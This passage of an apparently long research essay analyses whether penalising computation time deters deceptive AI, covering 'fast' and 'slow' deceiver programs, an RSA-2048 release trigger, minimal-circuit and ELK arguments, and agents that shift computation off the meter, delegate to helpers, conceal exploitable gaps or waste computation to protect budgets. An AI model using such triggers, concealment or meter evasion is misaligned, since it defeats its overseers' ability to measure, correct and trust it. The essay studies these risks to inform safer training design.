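    goal = stored_version_of_designers_goal
    return search(task, goal)

slow_deceiver(task):
    goal = simple_goal
    return search(task + outside_world, goal)

fast_deceiver(task):
    if released(task): goal = simple_goal
    else: goal = stored_version_of_designers_goal
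    return search(task, goal)
```

The slow deceiver has only its own simple goal, and it plans over the training task and the outside world together. On every task, it has to infer that it can reach the outside world only by doing well in training, then work out what doing well means. The fast deceiver stores both its own goal and the training goal, along with a test for whether it is still in training.

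A deceptive program could decide when to misbehave by using a test that designers cannot fake. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A program that misbehaves only after it receives the factors would behave perfectly throughout training. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, so the test adds almost nothing to the running time.

| Program | What it stores besides the search procedure | What it computes besides the task |
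|---|---|---|
| Honest | the designers' goal | nothing |
| Slow deceiver | a simple goal, and how to combine the task with the outside world | why to do the task, what the designers want, and plans for the outside world |
| Fast deceiver | both goals and the test | the result of the test |

The fast deceiver is both longer and slower than the honest program, so a preference for short programs and a preference for fast ones both count against it, though only slightly. The slow deceiver is slower than the honest program but may be shorter. If c(x) is the length of a component x, it is shorter when

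c(designers' goal) > c(simple goal) + c(combining the task with the outside world)

An example with invented figures shows how large the penalty on time must be. Suppose the honest program needs 1,000 bits to store the designers' goal, while the slow deceiver needs 100 for the simple goal and another 100 for the instructions for combining the two environments. The deceiver is then 800 bits shorter. Suppose also that each task takes a million steps and the deceptive reasoning adds 10,000. If training penalises each bit by 1 and each step by λ, it favours the honest program when 10,000λ exceeds 800, that is, when λ exceeds 0.08.

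The argument works only if training penalises every step, rather than the logarithm of time as in Levin's Kt. Going from 1,000,000 steps to 1,010,000 adds only 0.014 to the logarithm, far too little to offset the honest program's extra 800 bits. The slow deceiver would have to run 2^800 times as long as the honest program before Kt favoured the honest one. Schmidhuber's speed prior, in its strict sense, penalises length even more heavily relative to time, so it does almost nothing against this kind of deception.

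The three programs compared in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* use the same search procedure with different goals plugged in. Commenters questioned this setup, and one doubted that training produces programs whose goals are so easy to swap. The author agreed that real networks would look nothing like this, but thought the comparison would hold for whatever program does the searching.

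Another commenter suggested a deceiver that stores a simple goal and a test for whether it has been released, and works out the designers' goal when it needs it. The author replied that an honest program could save space in the same way. For example, a customer service chatbot whose only goal is to do whatever the people around it seem to want would see that they want polite service and provide it. A chatbot that wants to make paperclips would have to make the same observation, but it would first have to realise that pleasing people now will lead to more paperclips later. The commenter eventually accepted that the deceiver must be either slower or longer than the honest program. The author's reply also weakens the case that simplicity favours deception, provided that "do what these people want" is about as short as the deceiver's own goal.

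### Storing a conclusion or working it out again

Whether the slow deceiver beats the honest program depends on whether storing what the designers want takes less computation than working it out each time. The post's author expects that it does, because finding a fact by searching means considering several wrong candidates first. Chess programs offer some support. Programmers have given them better rules of thumb for choosing which moves to examine, and a program without a few years' worth of those improvements needs vastly more computation to play as well.

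But what the designers want may be fairly obvious, unlike good chess heuristics, which are hard to discover. The commenter who proposed the alternative deceiver argued that the time a program needs to work out what the designers want approaches zero as programs become more capable. The post's author describes the case for storing this information as an intuition and suggests measuring how long learned programs take to work out a given fact, which researchers could do before much more advanced systems exist.

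Hubinger raises a further problem in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. A deceptive program with memory can work out the designers' goal once and look it up afterwards. In the example above, 10,000 steps of reasoning spread over 1,000 tasks add only 10 steps to each, so the penalty per step would have to exceed 80 instead of 0.08. The post's author accepts this point and recommends that designers avoid giving models memory that carries over between training episodes.

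Memory inside the network's weights is less of a problem. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion such as "do well in training" may take up as much space as a stored goal, which would remove the space saving that favoured the deceiver. Once the conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, further training might also strengthen it and discard the goal that led to it.

### Making training sensitive to the extra time

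An ordinary neural network sends every input through the same layers, so it takes the same time whatever it computes. A deceptive network is therefore no slower than an honest one. Deceptive reasoning can still lower the network's score by taking up layers it could have used for the task, but not if there are layers to spare.

The post proposes a way round this for networks that can run the same layers repeatedly. The designer starts with a small number of repetitions, trains the network, and allows a few more only if it does badly. Suppose an honest program needs 7 repetitions to do the task well and the slow deceiver needs 8. A designer who adds one repetition at a time will stop at 7, where only the honest program fits. A designer who goes from 5 to 10 allows both, and training may then favour the deceiver because it is simpler. The steps must therefore be small enough to stop before the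 deceiver fits, but the designer doesn't know how many extra repetitions deception takes. The method also requires a clear point at which performance becomes good enough, but performance usually improves gradually.

A limit of this kind must allow enough computation for the hardest tasks. Paul Colognese notes in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) that a program can use the time left over on easy tasks for deception. Suppose nine tasks in ten take 100 steps and the tenth takes 1,000. A program that uses 50 extra steps for deception on each easy task stays within a limit of 1,000 steps, but its average rises from 190 steps to 235. Colognese therefore recommends penalising the average amount of computation.

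He suggests several ways to do this, such as training a second model to predict how many repetitions each task needs, or adding outputs to a network's earlier layers and rewarding it for answering there. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* claims that ordinary training methods cannot adjust the number of repetitions, but a commenter pointed out that Graves's halting networks already did so in 2016. The post's author worried that such a network could get around the penalty by making its later outputs larger to offset the low weight that halting gives them.

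A program that is already deceptive could interfere with these methods too. Colognese imagines one that leaves a crucial detail of the task until last, so that it never has an answer ready early and always gets more time to think. He advises separately training the model that sets the number of repetitions, so that a deceptive program cannot influence it.

Colognese's main argument is that misbehaviour uses computation without improving performance, so a penalty on average computation makes training less likely to select a program that misbehaves. He grants that the fastest program that does well might still misbehave, but he hopes that training searches a varied enough range of programs for every misbehaving one to have an honest twin that does the same work on the task without the misbehaviour. The twin would perform equally well and use less computation, so training should prefer it. This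 argument works for the fast deceiver, whose test contributes nothing to its performance. It works less well for the slow deceiver, which does the task only because of the reasoning that would be removed. Its twin has to store the designers' goal instead, which makes the twin faster but also longer, so the outcome again depends on the relative penalties for length and time. Colognese's definition of misbehaviour also excludes anything that helps performance, including the slow deceiver's reasoning about why it should do well.

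### How much reasoning deception takes

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three kinds. A deceptive program has to decide that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to check whether the time has come to escape or seize power. It may also undermine its designers in the meantime, for example by putting hidden flaws into the code it writes for them, in which case it has to avoid getting caught.

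A capable program may decide very quickly to do well in training. It only has to notice that it will achieve more if its designers leave it alone and that good results will persuade them to. Carlsmith thinks that checking for opportunities to act against its designers could take much more work if they set traps and monitor the program closely. He compares it to deciding whether to commit a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into committing one. Too much checking hurts the program's performance, which training penalises, but if it checks too little it may miss its chance while its designers learn how to stop it.

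Active sabotage needs the most reasoning of the three, since the program has to invent excuses and keep them consistent. A murderer likewise has to make up a story that fits everything the police might find out, while an innocent person can just remember what happened. Designers can increase the computation that deception requires. Colognese notes that testing programs for deception forces deceptive ones to use computation to pass the tests, which makes a penalty on time more effective.

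Carlsmith also roughly estimates the smallest of these costs, the decision to do well in training. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision takes 10 steps, and the network starts on the task only afterwards, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He compares this with the space saved by a simpler goal, assuming that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth (0.0001 per cent) of a network with a trillion parameters. Deception would then have an overall advantage only if training favoured a one per cent saving in parameters more than 1,000 times as strongly as a one per cent saving in computation. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely, although he calls the calculation initial and hazy.

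One of his caveats is that a network can do several things at once. Suppose the 10 steps of deceptive reasoning occupy only 1 per cent of each layer they pass through, while the rest of the layer works on the task. Their share of the computation falls from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, and a ratio of 10, rather than 1,000, is then enough to favour deception. Memory would reduce that share further.

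Training also has to be sensitive enough to respond to such small differences. Carlsmith thinks they could easily be outweighed by larger influences, such as how long training lasts or how much room a model has to write out its reasoning. In the rewards for brief reasoning that Lee and colleagues tested, for example, a bonus of 0.3 is spread over 8,192 tokens, so 50 extra tokens of deceptive reasoning reduce the reward for a correct answer by about 0.002. If the length of correct answers typically varies by 500 tokens for other reasons, the extra 50 are a tenth the size of that variation. Over a long training run the effect could still add up. But a penalty on tokens applies only to reasoning that the model writes down, and the 10 steps in Carlsmith's example take place inside the network.

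He mentions another possible disadvantage of deception but gives it little weight. If two people stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually get paid and can then make paperclips, the first will probably do it better, because his tastes and habits suit the work. If the same is true of AI systems, an honest program might score higher as well as run faster.

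Carlsmith's best guess is that a deceptive program's extra reasoning hurts it more than its simpler goal helps it, though he doesn't think either effect is strong. He gives more weight to the observation that a great many different goals would lead a program to do well in training for deceptive reasons, so he is unwilling to rule deception out.

### How strong the penalty can be

If the deceptive reasoning takes little time, a designer might penalise time more heavily. As with the primality programs, a very heavy penalty favours a table of stored answers, which doesn't scheme but is useless on new inputs. Colognese suggests testing candidate programs on new inputs and rejecting those that fail. A commenter objected that the fastest program to pass would usually be the same kind of table with just enough extra entries.

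Hubinger sees double descent as further evidence against strong penalties. As networks trained on the same data get larger, their performance on new data first improves, then worsens until they are just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then improves again. If size is a fair measure of speed, the fastest network that fits the data is therefore one of the worst. Hubinger also offers a counterargument, that double descent applies to a network's total size and not to its depth. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a designer may be able to penalise depth with little loss of performance.

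Developers already favour speed to some extent, because their computation for training is limited. If they double the number of repetitions per task, they can train on only half as many tasks. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* argues that there is a natural level of pressure towards speed that does little harm to performance and may be enough to prevent deception. Hubinger is more sceptical. He expects that favouring speed would probably increase safety somewhat but might reduce performance. He also objects that many of the arguments show only that a suitable balance between speed and simplicity exists, not how to find it.

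A designer can't find the right penalty by trial and error, because both programs behave equally well in training. In the earlier example, the objective favours the honest program when the penalty per step is above 0.08. A designer who sets it at 0.05 gets the slow deceptive program and can't tell from the training results.

### Fast searches that find deceptive programs

Even a perfectly chosen penalty might not rule out deceptive programs. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem is always free of "daemons", his term for parts that pursue unintended goals of their own. Cutting out a daemon should leave a smaller circuit that still solves the problem, but no efficient procedure can do this if the daemon's workings are sufficiently scrambled together with the rest of the circuit. In that case, the smallest circuit might still be free of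 daemons, but most of the obvious ways of proving it would fail.

Hubinger gave a conditional answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He considers a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them has to learn. For example, each task might be to classify an image using a different set of labelled examples. For each task, the circuit searches for a good policy, then follows it. Hubinger assumes that this search finds a deceptive policy on at least one task.

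He then combines the set into a single task, which begins by picking one of the original tasks at random and continues as that task. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score over the set, so the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average on the set is also the smallest that reaches that score on the combined task. This circuit behaves deceptively on one of the original tasks, so the combined task is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

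As a commenter pointed out, the proof uses no facts about deception and would work for any other property. Everything specific to deception is in the two assumptions that the smallest circuit runs a search and that this search sometimes finds a deceptive policy.

Another commenter disputed the first assumption, arguing that a circuit that already contains the right policy doesn't need to search for it, so the smallest circuit should contain no search. Hubinger replied that stored policies take up more room as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For example, if each stored policy needs 1,000 gates and a learning procedure needs 10 million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 10,000 tasks. The commenter accepted that a table of policies would eventually become too large, but expected a collection of good heuristics to replace it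 rather than a general search.

The second assumption relies on the fact that the policy that is quickest to find isn't necessarily the fastest to run. In a toy maze, for example, the proper route takes 20 steps but needs 6 instructions, each of which can be left, right or straight on. A fire escape takes 60 steps but needs only one instruction. A program that tries routes in order of the number of instructions finds the fire escape within its first 3 attempts. It would have to try all 363 shorter lists of instructions before reaching the proper route. Even if each attempt takes just one step, that is far more than the 40 steps the proper route would save. An agent that solves the maze once and is penalised for both search and walking steps should therefore take the fire escape.

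The fire escape stands for a deceptive policy, which may be short and easy to find but slow to run. A penalty on total time favours a quick search, and a quick search tends to find short programs. Penalising time can therefore favour simple policies inside the circuit, which may favour deception again. Hubinger notes that the circuit's search is in a sense aimed at the right thing, since it looks for a policy that solves the problem.

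A designer might try to penalise the running time of the policy that the search returns, separately from the time the search takes. To do this, the designer would have to find the point inside the network where the search ends and the policy begins. A deceptive policy with information about the penalty could create a false boundary somewhere else.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior* doesn't fully accept Hubinger's proof. Its author doubts that an inner search could find much better strategies than training could have found with a little more effort, and knows of no deeply nested searches in nature. But Hubinger's argument needs only one inner search. He acknowledges that it may not apply directly to real machine learning systems.

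### Translating what a model knows or simulating a judge

A program can mislead people without hiding an aim of its own. One commenter on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* described an agent that learns to keep diamonds safe while people judge its work through cameras, and that will fool the cameras if it gets the chance. The author agreed that the argument about speed doesn't apply to this agent, because it pursues what training rewarded and has no second goal to reason about.

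Research on eliciting latent knowledge deals with this kind of problem. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the model's calculations may represent the theft even though the image looks normal. The designers therefore train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the model's calculations, but they can train it only on cases where people know the right answer.

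Two different reporters could do well in that training. A direct translator finds the part of the model's calculations that concerns the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. They give the same answers as long as people judge correctly. When the thief fools the person watching, only the translator reports that the diamond is gone.

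Christiano and colleagues hoped that a penalty on computation time might favour the translator. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the world, whereas the translator can look up something the model has already calculated. But Hubinger explains in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that the translator's work grows with how much the model knows, while the simulator's grows with how much a person knows. If the model knows far more than any person, the translator may need more computation.

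The hopeful reply is that the translator should make fewer mistakes than the simulator when both use the same amount of computation. No reporter of finite size reasons perfectly, and its answers become more accurate as it spends more computation on a question. The translator can also use all the work the model has already done. Hubinger considers this argument fragile because it assumes that the training questions are hard enough for the simulator to get some of them wrong. If the simulator answers them all correctly, the translator's greater accuracy gives it no advantage in training.

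A penalty on running time alone leads to a table of memorised answers, so program length has to be penalised too. The translator must therefore also have a lower total penalty on time and length than every other possible reporter. Suppose the simulator takes a million steps per answer and the translator takes 10,000, but the translator's program is 5 million bits longer. With a penalty of 1 per bit, training favours the translator only if the penalty per step is above about 5. If a more capable model describes the world in concepts further from human ones, its translator might be 50 million bits longer than the simulator. With the same running times, the penalty per step would then have to exceed about 50. Hubinger has looked at many terms that a designer could add to help the translator, and all the ones he has found also need a penalty on length. None of them is a complete solution if the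 translator can be arbitrarily more complex than the simulator.

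## Reasons to move computation out of sight

A penalty on computation can act from outside an agent, by making training favour one program over another. When the penalty is part of the agent's own objective, the agent can also respond to it directly, for instance by finding ways to compute that avoid the penalty. In the objective U − λC, C is metered computation, meaning whatever computation the designer's instruments record. Unmetered computation does not lower the objective, however much electricity it uses.

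An agent might move computation to where it isn't measured. It might also hide that it has done so, or hide how much work and budget it has left. Moving and hiding have different causes, though people often treat them as one worry. An agent has a reason to move computation if it is penalised only for measured computation and some computation goes unmeasured. To have a reason to hide anything, it also needs to face someone who would act on the truth in a way it wants to avoid. An agent that is penalised for effort won't spend any on hiding things if nobody would act on them.

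### What the meter leaves out

Suppose a task takes n steps, and each step costs λ on the metered machine. The agent could move the task to another system, which takes a fixed effort F to set up and costs κ per step in fees or poorer results. It gains by moving the task when

n(λ − κ) > F

Suppose λ = 0.02, κ = 0.005 and F = 3. The agent then moves any task longer than 200 steps. If the designer doubles λ to make the agent more economical, the threshold falls to about 86 steps. A higher λ gives the agent more reason both to save computation and to move it. A designer who tests the agent only on short tasks will see it do all its work on the metered machine.

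A budget, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to move computation out of sight only when a task needs more steps than the budget allows. If the agent may use 1,000 steps without penalty, it has no reason to move a 900-step task.

Several of the computation costs described earlier leave out the work of building a table in advance, the use of extra processors or the calculations inside a language model's network. An agent can exploit these omissions openly and without deceiving anybody, because it is maximising the objective as the designer wrote it.

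### Helpers and successors

Delegation is the main example in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, where Megan Kinniment explains why it is hard to stop an agent from avoiding computation costs this way. The cost should include thinking that the agent delegates or leaves to a successor, but not all the thinking that people will do in future, even though the agent will have influenced some of it.

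*Mild optimization* observes that even a person who wants to put in only a reasonable effort may end up building an AI to do the work, because that is easier. Building it takes limited effort, so it counts as a lazy solution for the builder, yet the result is a system that optimises hard. The page proposes that the optimising done by anything an agent creates, on purpose or by accident, should count towards the agent's own total. The agent could then build a helper that optimises as mildly as it does, but not one that optimises harder.

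Applying that rule means deciding what counts as a helper. A thermostat also pushes part of the world towards a target, and few designers would want to penalize an agent for installing one. Many cases fall between a thermostat and a second agent. *Mild optimization* suggests that a satisficer is sure to stay mild only if it does all its thinking locally, with fixed and known algorithms, and builds nothing that computes more than a pocket calculator. Such an agent could not do much of what people want from an advanced AI.

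Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, examines the same problem for impact penalties, which are meant to stop an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward when any robot first reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily this robot could reach a red button, compared with a world in which it had done nothing. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot takes a long detour to avoid the penalty.

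The robot can do better by building a second robot from nearby parts and sending it down the short corridor. The first robot stays where it is, so its distance from the red button never changes and it incurs no penalty. The second robot collects the reward.

If the second robot obeys orders, however, the first can in effect reach the red button by shouting "go south!" at the right moment, so the penalty applies. To escape the penalty, the first robot has to give up some control over the second. Armstrong concludes that when a penalty depends on what an agent could do in future, the agent can evade it by restricting its own options.

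A computation charge seems easier to escape because it lacks this catch. The meter counts steps on the first agent's machine, and controlling the helper adds only the few steps needed to give it orders. The agent can therefore keep full control of its helper and still avoid most of the charge.

Armstrong also shows why extending a penalty to the helper is difficult. The helper might be a boulder that rolls down the corridor, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. Similarly, a penalty on computation requires a way to tell which physical processes are computing. An architect can find the best shape for an arch by calculating it, or by hanging a chain from two hooks and turning its curve upside down. If the penalty doesn't count the chain, the agent can use it to compute without being penalised. If the penalty does count it, the designer needs a rule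 for how many steps a hanging chain performs.

One way round this is to penalise the agent for using something more basic than computation. A commenter on Kinniment's post suggests negentropy, roughly the usable physical order that a process consumes, and argues that the system would then be "genuinely bounded". The penalty would cover the chain, the boulder and the second robot. But it would also cover driving a lorry, so it would no longer be specific to thinking.

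A meter that covers everything the agent causes has a worse side effect, because it also counts people's thinking, including the thinking they do to supervise the agent. If the agent is penalised for every minute that somebody spends reading its report, it has a reason to write a report that nobody will study closely. It also has a reason not to ask for permission, because the person would have to think before replying.

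### Returning a program instead of an answer

An agent can also postpone computation. If its objective penalises only the computation it does before handing over its answer, it can hand over a program that computes the answer when somebody runs it.

In an invented example, an agent has to plan a day's deliveries. A good plan is worth 100, a rough one 60, and the objective subtracts 1 for each unit of computation.

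| What the agent hands over | Value | Computation before | Computation after | Net value, charge ends at hand-over | Net value, charge includes execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rough plan | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A good plan | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A program that finds a good plan | 100 | 5 | 60 | 95 | 35 |

If the charge stops when the agent hands over the program, the agent chooses the program. This uses 65 units of computation in total, compared with 40 for working out the good plan directly, so the charge increases total computation. If the charge also covers execution, the program becomes the agent's worst option, and the agent works out the good plan itself.

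The penalty per unit of execution has to be close enough to the penalty per unit of deliberation. If the objective subtracts e for each unit after the hand-over, the program nets 95 − 60e, which is more than 60 whenever e is below about 0.58. Penalising execution at half the rate of deliberation therefore does not close the gap.

Sometimes an agent hands over a program because delaying computation saves some of it, and not to avoid the charge. Suppose the best plan depends on which of ten roads will be closed tomorrow. Working out a good plan for every case takes 400 units, far more than the plans are worth. A program that waits to see which road is closed takes 65 units and nets 35 after every unit is charged. A full charge for execution therefore leaves this option open.

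The remedy also depends on measuring the program's computation wherever it runs. If a customer runs it on her own laptop, the designer's instruments don't record that computation. The program could also return another program, so a charge that covers only the first one fails in the same way as a charge that ends at the hand-over.

### How far a flawed charge protects itself

As Kinniment argues, even a flawed charge may protect itself for a while, because an agent that pays for thinking may settle on an ordinary action before it finds an escape. The difficulty is repetition. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of escaping at each step, its chance of having escaped within 100 steps is

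1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If the chance of escape is about 1 per cent at each step, the chance of escape within 300 steps is 95 per cent. To keep the chance over 100 steps to 1 per cent, the designer would need a chance of about 1 in 10,000 at each step. Kinniment says that a constant chance of escape would have to be very low, or the number of steps limited, unless some further technique keeps the agent mild.

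A designer could limit the number of steps by restarting the agent every ten steps with the charge intact. The chance that at least one of ten runs includes an escape is still 63 per cent, but each escape lasts at most ten steps. This fails if the effects of an escape survive the restart, for example because the agent left a helper running elsewhere.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so it could overstate or understate the risk. If the agent considers the same few actions at every step and none of them is an escape, repetition adds no risk. But an agent that considers the most promising actions first may find an escape at once. Delegation is a fairly obvious one, since people with too much to do tend to think of it early.

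Kinniment's search model, in which the agent draws strategies at random until one is good enough, shows how quickly partial escapes could build on one another. Suppose the agent draws five strategies per decision on average, and one strategy in a thousand halves the computation cost of every later draw. The first halving then takes 200 decisions on average. Each halving makes the agent draw about 1.4 times as many strategies per decision, so the next one comes sooner. The first five halvings take about 560 decisions and the next five only about 100. By then, the cost per draw is around a thousandth of its original level. Someone who watched the first 500 decisions would have little warning that the cost was about to fall so quickly.

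### When hiding the shift pays

The agent has a reason for secrecy only if the designer would act on what they notice. Suppose an agent has found a gap that saves it 2 per round, with 100 rounds to go, and the designer will close the gap on noticing it. Hiding the gap is then worth up to 200 to the agent, so the agent will hide it if concealment costs less than 2 per round.

The agent has this motive for hiding only if it also cares about later rounds. An agent that cares only about the current round will still use the gap to shift computation whenever that helps, but it loses nothing if the designer closes the gap afterwards. If the designer can punish the agent within the same round, though, even a short-sighted agent has a reason to hide.

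The charge for computation at first discourages an agent from hiding its computation, because working out how to hide it also takes computation. This protection ends once the agent can compute somewhere without being charged, because it can plan the concealment there too.

Designers might reward agents for reporting gaps, but a fixed reward doesn't work well. If the reward is always 50, the agent does best to use the gap for nearly all 100 rounds and report it at the end, collecting both the savings and the reward. To get an immediate report, the designer has to make the reward fall with each round of delay by more than the 2 that the gap saves. A reward that starts at 300 and falls by 3 per round would work, whenever the agent finds the gap. But the designer has to set the reward before knowing how much the gap saves, and if it saves 4 per round, the agent will wait again.

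### Why the overseer cannot simply ask

An overseer could instead ask the agent how much computation it has used and how much it still needs. The revelation principle, a standard result in economics, makes this sound promising. Under this principle, any outcome that players can reach in equilibrium under some set of rules is also an equilibrium outcome under rules where they truthfully report their private information to a mediator, who then makes the moves they would have made. Nobody gains by lying, because the mediator would then choose the liar's moves based on false information.

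Halpern and Pass show that the principle fails when computation or communication is costly. In their example, two players each hold a long binary number of, say, 1,000 digits. The two numbers are either identical or match in only a few places, say 10 at most. Each player earns 1 for correctly saying which is the case if the players have communicated fewer than 12 bits, and nothing otherwise.

The agents can solve the problem by each sending their first 11 bits to a mediator, who says whether the two sequences are the same. Sequences that differ match in at most 10 places, so they cannot match in all of the first 11, and the mediator's answer is always right. Reporting the full number takes 1,000 bits and gains the agents nothing more, so full reporting cannot be an equilibrium with any mediator.

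Because the principle fails, a designer can no longer assume that some arrangement with full and truthful reports does as well as any other. The example doesn't show that computation costs make agents dishonest, since nobody lies in it and an overseer of such players would lose nothing by accepting 11 bits. The lost guarantee matters when an overseer asks how much work remains, because finding out exactly how long a calculation will take can require doing most of it. An agent that pays for computation will give a rough figure, which the overseer may find hard to tell from a false one.

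Larson and Sandholm, in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents* (2005), recover a version of the principle by having agents report more. Each agent reports its algorithms, what it knows about how well they perform, its computing costs, and the particular problems it faces. The mediator then does the computation for the agent and charges it what that computation would have cost. The agent gains nothing by lying, for the same reason as before.

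Larson and Sandholm consider this unrealistic because an agent would have to describe its whole way of working in a single step, and the mediator would need enough computing power to do every agent's computation. These objections carry less weight when the agent is a program that its developer already owns and runs. But the developer can then count all of the agent's computation anyway, so asking for a full account works when the original problem of measuring that computation has already been solved.

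### Working on somebody else's problem

Computation costs can also lead agents to do thinking that has no direct use for their own task. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* (2001), Larson and Sandholm study bidders who must compute what an item is worth to them, for instance by planning how they would use it. Each step of this computation has a cost. The bidders can also compute what the item is worth to a rival, which Larson and Sandholm later call strategic deliberation.

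The Vickrey auction normally gives bidders no reason to do this. They submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows their own valuation does best by bidding exactly that amount, whatever the others do.

An invented example shows what changes when valuations are costly to compute. A large firm values the item at 90 or 20, with equal probability, and can find out which for free. A small firm values it at 80 with probability 1/4 and otherwise at 0, and must pay 6 to find out. Without computing, the small firm cannot expect to gain, because it would either lose to a bid of 90 or pay 20 for an item worth 20 to it on average.

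If the small firm computes its own valuation first, it profits only when it values the item at 80 and the large firm values it at 20. This happens one time in eight and yields 60, so the expected profit is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5. The small firm could instead start by computing the large firm's valuation, at a cost of 1. Half of the time it finds a valuation of 90 and gives up. The other half of the time it goes on to compute its own valuation, and expects to make 15 − 6 = 9. Its expected profit is then 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, so it does better by computing its rival's valuation first. This remains true as long as computing the rival's valuation costs less than 3, half the cost of computing its own.

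The distinction between a price and a budget also matters here. Larson and Sandholm compare bidders who pay for each step of computation with bidders who can compute for free until a deadline. In Vickrey auctions for a single item, and in English auctions, where bidders openly outbid each other, strategic deliberation occurs in some equilibria when bidders pay for computation, but never when they only face a deadline. When bidders compete for combinations of several items, it can occur in either case.

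The English auction is the more surprising case, because rivals' bids reveal information without any computation. A bidder who can predict the result of its own computation takes advantage of this by bidding without computing, then doing the computation only if it wins. But when both bidders are uncertain about what their computations will show, one may still use computation to investigate the other before deciding whether to stay in the auction.

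It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. Larson and Sandholm, in *Experiments on deliberation equilibria in auctions* (2004), looked for it in auctions where two firms compete for a contract and the lowest bid wins. They took data on the difficulty of the bidders' problems from a real dispatch centre with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries, and from a standard set of factory scheduling problems. They calculated the equilibria for many combinations of costs.

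When each bidder paid the same for working on either problem, no equilibrium included strategic deliberation. In a further test with the scheduling problems, the first bidder paid 100 for a step on its own problem, while the price of a step on its rival's problem fell gradually from 100. Both bidders worked only on their own problems until that price dropped below 97, at which point the first bidder began with its rival's problem. A discount of just over 3 per cent was therefore enough to produce strategic deliberation in this case. The bidders could compute for only two steps, and Larson and Sandholm warn that strategic deliberation might also appear with equal costs if bidders could compute for longer.

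If an auctioneer tries to prevent the waste by publishing the information that bidders would otherwise spend computation to get, bidders may have a reason to lie. Suppose the large firm has a valuation of 20 and announces a valuation before the small firm decides whether to compute, and the sealed bids follow. If the large firm tells the truth, the small firm computes its own valuation and outbids it a quarter of the time, so the large firm expects to gain 15. If the large firm claims 90 and the small firm believes it, the small firm gives up and the large firm wins the item for free, a gain of 20. But once the small firm expects this, it learns nothing from the announcement and goes back to investigating its rival.

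Larson and Sandholm prove a general version of this dilemma in their 2005 paper, though they print only an outline of the full proof. They require that the auctioneer not do the bidders' thinking, that no bidder gain by working on another's problem, and that no bidder gain by acting as though its true valuation were impossible. They show that if every bidder can affect the outcome, no rules satisfy all these conditions for every possible kind of bidder, although rules that always follow one particular bidder's preferences do. If the rules reveal enough about a rival that bidders don't need to investigate it, the rival has a reason to mislead them.

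The theorem concerns all possible bidders, so some rules may still work for particular kinds of bidder. In *Informationally Simple Incentives*, Gleyze and Pernoud (2023) study when agents have no reason to learn about one another's preferences. They show that, exceptional cases aside, a mechanism has this property exactly when it satisfies a separability condition. They also point out that when agents can pay to learn about one another, every agent can have a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if the mechanism has this property.

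An overseer deciding whether to check an agent's work is in a similar position to the small firm. Checking takes resources, and whether it is worthwhile depends on something the agent knows. If the overseer relies on signs the agent controls, such as how confident it sounds, an agent that would rather avoid a check has a reason to produce those signs.

### Budgets that shrink when the agent doesn't use them

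An agent may also want to hide how much computation it needs. Economists call one version of this problem the ratchet effect. The classic example is a factory in a planned economy that beat its target one year and got a higher target the next, so managers avoided producing too much. The same incentive leads an office to spend the rest of its money in the last month of the year to protect next year's budget.

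This two-round example uses invented figures. An overseer gives an agent 100 units of computation for a task. An easy task needs 60 units and a hard one needs all 100, and the first task is equally likely to be either. A finished task is worth 10 to both the agent and the overseer, and an unfinished one is worth 6. A second task follows, which has the same difficulty as the first with probability 3/4. The overseer has to book the computation for the second task in advance at 0.04 per unit.

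Suppose the first task is easy and the agent stops after 60 units. The overseer now expects another easy task. Booking 60 units gives an expected value of 9 at a cost of 2.4, which leaves 6.6. Booking 100 units guarantees the full value of 10 but costs 4, which leaves 6. The overseer therefore cuts the budget to 60, and the agent can expect 9 from the second task instead of 10.

The agent can avoid this loss by running 40 units of pointless calculation, so that the easy task looks hard. If it always does this, the overseer sees 100 units in use every time. As far as the overseer can tell, the second task is then equally likely to be easy or hard, so it does better by booking 100 units, which leaves 6, than by booking 60, which leaves 5.6. The agent keeps its budget and gains 1 from the extra calculation.

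The overseer can fix this by committing to the second budget in advance. If the agent can count on 100 units whatever happens, it gains nothing by wasting computation on the first task, and even the smallest penalty for using computation makes it stop at 60. The overseer allocates no more to the second task than it would have when the agent was hiding its needs, and it saves the 40 wasted units.

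The agent has to believe the promise, but the overseer will want to break it. After seeing that the first task took only 60 units, the overseer could gain 0.6 by cutting the budget. An agent that foresees this will keep wasting computation. The overseer can solve the problem by booking non-refundable capacity for both tasks at the start. Over a longer series of tasks, such a promise becomes more expensive, because the overseer keeps paying for capacity that it knows the agent probably won't need.

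A price on computation would also stop the waste once λ is above 0.025, because running 40 pointless units costs the agent 40λ and gains it 1. But the price also gives the agent a reason to move useful computation to where it isn't measured, which a generous budget didn't. The shrinking budget partly offsets this. If moving 40 units makes the agent appear to need less, it saves 40λ now but can expect to lose 1 later, so at prices below 0.025 an agent that looks ahead leaves the computation where it is measured.

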